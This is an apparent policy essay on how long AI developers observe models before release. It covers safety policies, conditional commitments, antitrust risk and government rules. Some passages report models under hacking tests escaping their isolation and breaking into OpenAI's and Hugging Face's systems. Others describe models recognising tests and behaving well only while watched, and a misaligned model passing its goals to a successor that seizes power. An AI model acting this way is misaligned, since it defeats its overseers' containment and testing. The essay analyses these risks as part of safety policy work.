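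*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter AI Futures Notes, argues that this gap may be more dangerous than an early release. Suppose a company uses a model to do AI research, and the model has goals its developers didn't intend. It could pass those goals on to a more capable successor, which might then be able to seize power. By the time the company decides whether to release the successor, it may be too late to stop it. A delay would also leave the public and most outside researchers unaware of what the newest systems can do, and concentrate power in the few companies that have them.

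The essay's main example is Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026, 105 days before Fable 5's general release. The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, and that developers should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

It also gives two arguments for delay. A delay probably reduces the immediate danger from people who would use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Release also lets rivals use the model in their own research or train their models on its output, which could speed up the race. The author thinks this is plausibly the biggest drawback of early release, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it.

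That guess depends heavily on how likely a takeover is and how much public awareness would help prevent one, and the essay offers no measurements of either. The argument also has little to do with ordinary product harms. A company's internal use of a model doesn't make its customers emotionally dependent on it, even if the gap widens.

A developer worried about both kinds of harm should delay internal research use by as much as general release, so that the gap doesn't grow. A stronger option, suggested in a footnote to the essay, is for companies to release models capable of automating AI research before using them for that research. This would remove the gap but expose the public to a model the company had barely observed.

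### Harm before release

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, thinks that delaying release focuses on the wrong stage. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote, according to Axios. He expects a clever model with bad goals to cause harm before release, during training or internal tests.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 supports him. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's staff took about a week to notice, so even a developer watching its own tests can be slow to detect harm.

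A longer wait before general release would not have prevented any of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, which would bring it business, but its account of the timing is correct.

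OpenAI has since moved some observation earlier. In November, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They will check whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors during training, evaluations and internal use. Apollo may publish the conditions and limits of its work, which will help readers judge the results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes similar work with the research groups METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company also argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

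Hobbhahn is right about models that attack computer systems, but his objection doesn't apply to harms that appear only once customers use a model. Observation during training could not have shown how millions of people would respond to GPT-4o over a year. A developer needs to watch for misbehaviour by the model before release and for harm to users afterwards.

More days of observation also may not solve the problem Chan raised, that models may suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that such suspicion rose from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in an experimental model. A model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and less when they strengthened it.

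If a model recognises a fraction *q* of tests and always behaves well in those, testers see only 1 − *q* of its true failure rate. If *q* is 20.6%, they need about 26% more tests to compensate. If *q* is 95%, they need 20 times as many, or 600,000 tests for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. If the model recognises every test, more testing can't help. Apollo Research therefore asks for deeper access to models, including their inner workings. Monitoring real use also helps, because the model can't safely treat every customer as a tester.

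### What developers would have to measure

For slow harms, the most useful figure is the number of people who have used the same model for a given length of time. A company with 500 million users can have none who have used its newest model for six months. To calculate this figure, the company would need to record which model each person used and when, including updates released without a new version number.

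It also has to learn how those people are doing, since someone who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to a chatbot. A developer could survey volunteers every few months and, when a new model is ready, keep a random group of them on the old one. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause. Detecting a change in average loneliness would take far fewer people than detecting a rare crisis. The developer should end the comparison early if one model proves clearly more harmful.

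Monitoring systems will miss some cases, and the developer should estimate how many. Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of conversations that the monitor did not flag, with privacy protections. If their findings suggest that the monitor catches only one serious case in five, the developer needs five times as many users to have the same chance of seeing a case as it would with a monitor that caught them all.

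For each harm it finds, the developer should record when the first case occurred, when someone recognised it and when someone traced it to the model. After enough cases, those dates would show whether observing for 30 more days is likely to reveal anything. The developer should also decide beforehand what result would make it postpone the next release, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result when a rival's launch puts it under pressure.

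A major change to a product can make earlier observations out of date, even if the model's name stays the same. Britain's AI Security Institute recommends testing again when a developer adds tools such as web search, lets a model handle longer texts or adapts it to a specialised field. If such a change could affect a harm that takes months to appear, the developer would have to restart the observation period.

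## Can developers bind themselves to wait, alone or by agreement?

A developer can decide in advance what would make it postpone a release, but it can also change its mind when a rival ships. Several companies have published safety policies to make such reversals harder. These policies mainly concern disasters such as a biological weapons attack, not slow harms to customers, but they still show how well developers keep a promise to wait when they face competition.

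### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of danger, with safeguards for each. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models or delay their release whenever its safeguards fell behind. Except in extreme emergencies, the promise didn't depend on what other companies did.

The company loosened this promise in stages. In October 2024 it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it also began allowing six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, instead of three, because the shorter cycle had pushed its teams towards frequent rather than thorough tests. Six months is more than three times Anthropic's current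 interval between releases. In May 2025 the company dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from the requirements of one of its security standards, eight days before it released the first model under that standard.

The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It explained that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and those that paused would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

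This argument is a version of the displacement claim, applied to influence over the technology instead of customers. It depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and how much influence it would lose by pausing, but the company estimated neither. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before finding out what it would lose by keeping it.

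Critics charge that a promise a company drops under pressure was never binding, and they are right that Anthropic's policy constrains the company very little. The board can change the policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, and Anthropic has to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect. Anthropic can therefore withdraw a promise without notice, so the policy relies on the embarrassment of doing so. The timing also supports the critics, because version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic began using Mythos internally. That may be a coincidence, and Anthropic still held Mythos-class models back from the public until June without the old promise.

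### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has an appendix on competitors. The table summarises the appendix's three commitments and adds the situation they do not cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead in "highly capable" models | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, but only while it believes its lead is significant |
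| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close rival has weak safety measures | Nothing specific | No, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

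The last row describes the race people worry about most. Anthropic promises to delay when it would lose little by waiting, because it is far ahead, or when its rivals are careful too. If one close rival is careless, Anthropic decides case by case. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

The promises to delay also cover only highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors. That sounds close to the second test, but Anthropic had clarified in July that overall progress must speed up. The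 commitments don't apply if AI's help only keeps progress constant when it would otherwise have slowed.

Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic says it will keep at least its present safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, publish safety goals and grade itself on them, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It calls the goals ambitious but not hard commitments. Outsiders review some of the risk reports, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The plans don't include a fixed observation period before a release, and at its current pace Anthropic could release two or three numbered models between reports.

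### How OpenAI and Google handle careless rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

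In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It described these protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless every relevant developer adopted them.

These clauses differ most when nobody is sure how careful a rival is, which is usually the case because companies know little about each other's unreleased models. OpenAI's wording is stricter here, since OpenAI stays bound until it can show that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic has to match its rivals' protection only once it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met its conditions, and its clause covers safeguards, so it could keep all of them and still release a new model every seven weeks.

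### Promises that depend on rivals

A *conditional commitment*, a promise to wait for as long as a rival does, aims to fix the weakness that Anthropic described. In the payoff example used earlier, two developers earn 10 each if both wait and 6 each if both ship. If only one ships, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. When one developer makes a conditional commitment, its rival can no longer count on earning 12 by shipping alone, because the developer would then ship too and both would earn 6. The developer also doesn't risk getting only 4.

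This works only if the developer finds out in time that its rival has broken the deal. Let *v* be the probability that it finds out in time. A rival that cheats earns 12 if nobody notices and 6 if the developer responds at once, or 12 − 6*v* on average. Keeping the promise earns 10, so cheating earns less if *v* is above one-third. If shipping alone were worth 20 instead of 12, *v* would have to be above 71%. Verification therefore has to be much more reliable in a race for overwhelming power than in ordinary competition for customers.

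A delay to general release is easier to verify than a pause in training or internal use, because customers can see what is on sale. It is also easier to call off. A developer with a finished model can release it within days of a rival's launch, while one that paused training needs weeks or months to catch up.

A promise to space out releases would need careful wording, because a developer could wait 90 days between numbered models and still ship most of the improvements as unnumbered updates. But if the agreement forbade all updates, developers couldn't repair harm they had already found.

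The number of rivals matters too. If a developer's promise depends on four others, and each independently has a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all four wait is only 66%. In the Semafor article *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026), Hoffman doubts that the industry would ever form a cartel like OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, certainly wants no part of one. The other developers could leave Meta out of a conditional commitment if it were well behind, but they would have to reconsider as it caught up.

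### From *Coordinated Pausing* to the employees' statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI company to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and no company paused. Felstead (2026) says in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because no company could be confident the others would follow.

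Later that year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more precise scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. Evaluators test each new frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume once their models meet agreed safety thresholds. As Felstead explains, this could work through public pressure, a formal agreement, or separate contracts between each developer and a common auditor.

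The scheme relies on a test that a model can fail before release. That suits risks such as hacking or biological weapons, but no such test could have shown what 17 months of GPT-4o would do to some of its users. For slow harms, an agreement would have to delay the next release until the current model had reached a set length of time or amount of public use, instead of stopping work on the current model.

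By 2026, employees of the AI companies were themselves calling for coordination. That July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

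Because so many senior people made the request, it is good evidence of the pressure they work under. But they did not commit themselves to anything. The request was also about AI that does AI research, not about when customers get new models. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government got involved.

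### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Anthropic has long argued for a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete to be safer. If that worked, rivalry would lengthen observation periods. Such a race requires customers, investors or employees to notice which company is safer and reward it, and they can't do so for harms that nobody has yet traced to a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei acknowledged that commercial incentives can instead produce a race to the bottom, and he proposed three steps to prevent one.

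Under the proposal, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These *embedded evaluators* would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei said that this pacing does not mean halting training.

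His rivals replied quickly. Within about an hour, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the chatbot Grok, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. The lawsuit described below quotes many of the rivals' posts, and Levine (2026) summarises them in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*.

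Altman's promise about evaluators was the most specific of these, and OpenAI has begun to carry it out with Apollo Research and other groups. None of the three promised to delay a product. In the nine and a half weeks after the essay, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together released five new numbered models, and the wait before each was no longer than its developer's median interval between releases.

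Embedded evaluators could nevertheless verify a conditional commitment, since they can see training and internal use. Amodei compares them to government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's sale of shares. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

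Karpf is right that an evaluator with no power to punish can't make a company wait, but under a conditional commitment, rivals punish a breach by going back to shipping. The evaluator only has to tell them promptly that someone has broken the deal. Evaluators can therefore be useful without government penalties, if their contracts let them report breaches to competitors. A company that pays its evaluators, or can end their access, has an obvious reason to resist such a clause.

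David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He has a point, because the law lets any of them do so, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model in November. It is also fair to ask why companies that believe their own warnings need permission first. But his challenge doesn't address the disadvantage of waiting alone, which is why the companies say they want to coordinate. A developer could answer him better by stating how long it would wait alone and how much longer it would wait if its rivals did the same. Amodei did this in part with Anthropic's 14-day wait.

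### Why an agreed delay may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Felstead explains that an agreement to limit output is a classic example of a *per se* violation, and that a coordinated pause looks like such an agreement because rival companies would promise each other to hold back their products.

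A plain agreement to delay general releases might be even easier to challenge in court than a pause in training. The delay would keep finished products from customers, so a court wouldn't have to guess what the developers might have built. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed that each would wait at least 90 days between new models, they would release roughly half as many numbered models a year as they do now.

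The developers would reply that the delay protects the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding in its ethics code and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The Court said the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, so an industry can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to stop racing because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards them because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product, but a company's lawyers could hardly count on that.

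He also points out that, to hold, a pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, but those same features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

A safety standard carries less antitrust risk because it governs how safe a product must be and leaves each company to decide when to sell it. Suppose the industry agreed that a developer should study at least 30,000 long-term users of its current model before replacing it. A company that recruited volunteers early, or kept older models in service, could meet the standard and release before its rivals. The companies would still compete, partly over who could learn about harm fastest. A standard that only required everyone to wait 180 days would look much more like a limit on output.

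Standards can also be a cover for collusion. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings, had recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The Court refused them immunity from antitrust law. It recognised that private safety standards can benefit competition when experts set them on the merits, through procedures that keep interested companies from biasing the result. The largest AI developers would therefore take a legal risk by writing a standard on their own, particularly one that smaller rivals couldn't afford to meet.

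| Arrangement | Can developers count on rivals to wait? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | No | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor | Partly, if the auditor can trigger a pause | Moderate, because one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| Developers agree directly to pause or delay | Yes, if they can verify it | High, because a court may refuse to weigh the benefits |
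| Developers adopt a common safety standard | They can count on the test, but not on a date | Lower, if the process is open and the standard doesn't simply limit output |

A company can publicly commit to a course of action on the condition that others wait, which falls somewhere between deciding alone and agreeing directly. The announcement by itself is not an agreement, but once rivals publicly accept it, a plaintiff can argue that the companies have made a deal.

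### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for AI chatbots made that argument six days after Amodei's essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September 2026 in a federal court in northern California, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. They are suing on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide and seek triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

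The subscribers rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They cite the July employee statement and allege that company representatives had met regularly since that month. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

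According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to private companies settling among themselves whether to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They don't argue that AI is safe or that companies must develop it as fast as possible.

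To win, the subscribers have to prove an agreement. Companies that act alike, or agree with an opinion, haven't necessarily agreed to do anything. American law also gives companies broad protection when they jointly ask the government to act, and much of Amodei's essay asked for government action. The weeks of joint work that Lehane confirmed could be stronger evidence if the companies compared release dates and not just methods for testing models.

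The subscribers also have to show that they lost something. Prices didn't rise, so they argue that they are paying the same for models that improve more slowly than they would under competition. Levine notes that they concede the effect hadn't yet reached the products on sale. Developers have released models frequently since then, which doesn't help the subscribers' case. Those releases could still contain smaller improvements, but proving that would require a convincing estimate of how good the models would otherwise have been.

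By early October all four companies had received the complaint and none had responded. OpenAI's answer was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The court had not certified the case as a class action, so the four plaintiffs could not yet represent other subscribers. It scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation. Felstead points out that a company that joined a coordinated pause would risk years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against joining, even if the company would probably win in court.

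### A waiver, an exemption or guidance

Amodei anticipated the legal problem. Huamani reports that in his essay he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and said the government would not need to take part in them. Two days later Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting on safety work. The subscribers present Amodei's request as a sign that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's reply as a sign that they went ahead anyway.

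The two positions are partly compatible. Companies can share test methods, warn each other about security flaws and give evaluators access with little legal risk, so Altman is right that this work can begin now. Amodei also wants limits on the rate of progress, which are much harder to agree on lawfully. His waiver might protect talks about such limits, but an agreement to delay releases would probably need more legal protection.

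Politicians have shown little interest in granting an antitrust exemption. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. The Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The request Law360 describes, for a broad exemption from both Congress and regulators, goes further than what Amodei asked for in public. Some opponents of corporate power are just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they think safety talks should go ahead if properly structured.

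For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate "the rollout of new capabilities". That wording covers general releases as well as training. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with the safety concerns under existing law.

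The Chamber chose the experts and quotes only seven answers, all anonymous, so these are informed opinions, not a survey of the profession. One expert thought ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation, but another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies or courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all. If the second expert is right, guidance could help companies write a standard but couldn't make an agreed delay lawful.

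Two of the experts suggested *business review letters*. A company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The developers could ask about a specific proposal before adopting it, such as a shared requirement to study long-term users before replacing a model. A favourable letter would remove much of the risk of a federal case, but subscribers could still sue, because the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the courts.

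Felstead argues that most of the antitrust problem would disappear if Congress required developers to stop when their models crossed specified thresholds, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. The same reasoning would apply to a law that set a minimum observation period. In June, he thought legislation was the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

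## Can governments require a minimum observation period?

A law could largely remove both obstacles to an agreed delay: distrust between rivals and the risk of an antitrust case.

Governments already impose waits like this in other industries. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies and usually wait 30 days before completing it. A company that wants to make a new chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days beforehand. The government can extend the wait in both cases. American and European rules on AI models don't yet require a comparable wait, although the US government has twice kept a new model from the public for a few weeks.

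### Thirty days, at most

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for new AI models. The framework would let developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

The framework covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, so it would not apply to a chatbot that encouraged delusions but lacked those abilities. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified testing process.

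Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could give the government access for a single day and still be within the order's terms. And because the period comes before even a limited release, there are no customers to observe.

The order expressly creates no power to license models or approve their release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order also does not penalise companies that do not take part, though these companies may find it harder to win government contracts.

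The period was originally going to be longer. A draft that Politico obtained and published on 22 May gave the government 90 days, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, says some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China and everyone else.

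The reported argument was about burdens on industry and competition with China. Nobody seems to have asked how many days it takes to find a dangerous flaw, so the 30-day figure is better evidence of what the companies would tolerate than of how long testers need.

### When the government held models back

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government went much further than the order allowed for when the Commerce Department issued export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreigners from using the models, but the company disabled both for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government did not publish its directive, which cited "national security authorities" (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). It lifted the controls on 30 June (Washington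 Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

While those controls were in force, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would begin with a preview limited to a small group of partners. Altman said the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, attributed the 13-day delay to government concerns about cybersecurity. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

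The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the two episodes made the framework voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank has long opposed Trump and can only infer what OpenAI's managers were thinking, but its inference is reasonable. A company is unlikely to refuse a request from a government that took a competitor's product off the market two weeks earlier.

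These pauses delayed public access, unlike most of the year's pauses. They also show that a government can impose a wait quickly. But they are a poor model for a minimum observation period because each applied to one company, had no fixed length and ended without published criteria. Rivals had no reason to expect the same wait.

The government finished the framework at the start of August, but the official who confirmed this on 3 August gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration declined to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check whether it still includes the 30-day limit or what happens when testers find a problem.

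### The White House Accord

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. It explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

The Accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the latest timetable, in which the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

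None of those deadlines concerns the release of a model. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed all its own procedures even if the public had already been using the model for six weeks. The Accord could still matter later, because auditors with access to company records could verify a waiting period if a law created one. When the companies signed the commitments, the White House was considering whether to make them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

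### What binding laws require

The European Union and three American states have passed laws on advanced models. All of these laws require developers to produce information, but none makes them wait a set number of days.

| Rule | Is it binding? | What developers must do | Minimum wait before general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | Nothing; they may give the government up to 30 days' access before a limited release | None |
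| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is; companies choose whether to sign the code | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | None |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | None |
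| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Meet similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | None |

The EU comes closest to requiring a minimum observation period. Companies that sign its code of practice agree to finish assessing a model's most serious risks before they put it on the European market, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. That can delay a release if the assessment takes a long time or goes badly, but the code sets no minimum period, so a developer that finishes its tests in a week may launch the next day.

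The EU's Act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the threshold for the strictest rules, but the developer doesn't have to hold the model back while the Commission reads the notice. California's law lets a developer publish its report on a new model on launch day.

These laws might still shorten the detection lag, because incident reports let a regulator compare cases across companies. They will do this better for sudden accidents than for slow harms. California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A slight increase in isolation among thousands of people over a year would not meet that definition.

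### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law in the November essay that announced Anthropic's own 14-day wait. One is a legal waiting period, with a recommended length of 60 to 90 days according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The observation period would delay a company's use of a new frontier model to improve later ones, but not the model's general release. A developer could finish a model on Monday, sell it to the public on Tuesday and still comply, as long as its own researchers didn't use it to build a more capable successor until the period ended.

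The rule might encourage early release, since a company that can't use its best model for research has less reason to keep it private. That would narrow the gap between internal and public access. But once the model was on sale, a rival could buy access and use it for its own AI research while the developer was still waiting to do the same. Unless the law restricted that use by anyone near the frontier, developers would have a reason to hide their models from each other.

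Two of Amodei's other principles, described in Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*, could delay a general release. One would require tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block both releases and internal training. The other would set capability thresholds that would block a model unless safety and security had kept up. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Either delay would last until the model met a condition, however long that took.

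Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and that some launches have slipped as a result. A condition like this makes sense for a harm the company already knows about, but nobody can write one for a harm that hasn't been recognised. That is the main argument for a rule based on time.

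### A standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry standards body. Such a body could set the length of an observation period and change it more easily than a legislature could. Amodei (2026) points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI changes enormously. If Congress had fixed the length by law in early 2025, when Google left 238 days between numbered releases, it would have been badly out of date by the summer of 2026.

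The body would need government backing to avoid the antitrust problems that Felstead describes. One model is FINRA, a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and has to approve most of its rules. A similar AI standards body could use the companies' expertise while leaving the final decision to officials. Officials would still have to reject any standard that mainly protected the companies writing it.

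### When the clock starts

A 90-day rule could mean several things, some of which would not give the public more time with each model. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 49 days and normally releases it immediately. The table shows what three possible rules would do, assuming the developer keeps training throughout.

| Rule | Days of public use before the next model arrives | Average age of the newest public model, counted from completion |
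|---|---|---|
| No rule | 49 | 24.5 days |
| Hold each finished model for 90 days before release | 49 | 114.5 days |
| Leave at least 90 days between releases | 90 | 45 days |
| Keep each model available for 270 days, with no limit on new releases | 49, but 270 for people who stay with the old model | 24.5 days |

Under a 90-day hold, the first release comes 90 days late. After that, a new model still reaches the public every 49 days, because the holds overlap. Testers get much more time with each model, but each is still the newest public model for only 49 days. The hold therefore helps with faults that testers can find without public use, such as hacking ability. It also widens the gap between internal and public models by 90 days.

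A minimum gap between releases gives the public longer with each model, with much less delay. Requiring developers to keep old models available causes no delay and allows the longest exposure, but it is expensive and depends on enough people continuing to use them. Keeping old models available looks like the best of the three options for noticing harm that builds up over months.

### Which models, and who decides

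A rule also needs a threshold for deciding which models it covers. California's law reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The American framework uses a model's hacking ability. Those are sensible thresholds for rules meant to prevent disasters, but the amount of slow harm a chatbot can do depends more on how many people talk to it and for how long. A rule aimed at slow harm could cover any model with, say, ten million monthly users, including a cheap one that is far from the frontier.

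The rule also has to cover improvements that developers release as unnumbered updates. A regulator could run a fixed set of test conversations on each update and treat it as a new model if enough of the answers changed. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and a change that barely shows up in the tests might still matter in long conversations. But a rule based on these tests would be harder to evade than one based on model names.

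The law also has to state what a developer may do during the wait. A government worried about both accidents inside the company and harm to customers would need two waiting periods, one for internal use and one for general release, which could run at the same time.

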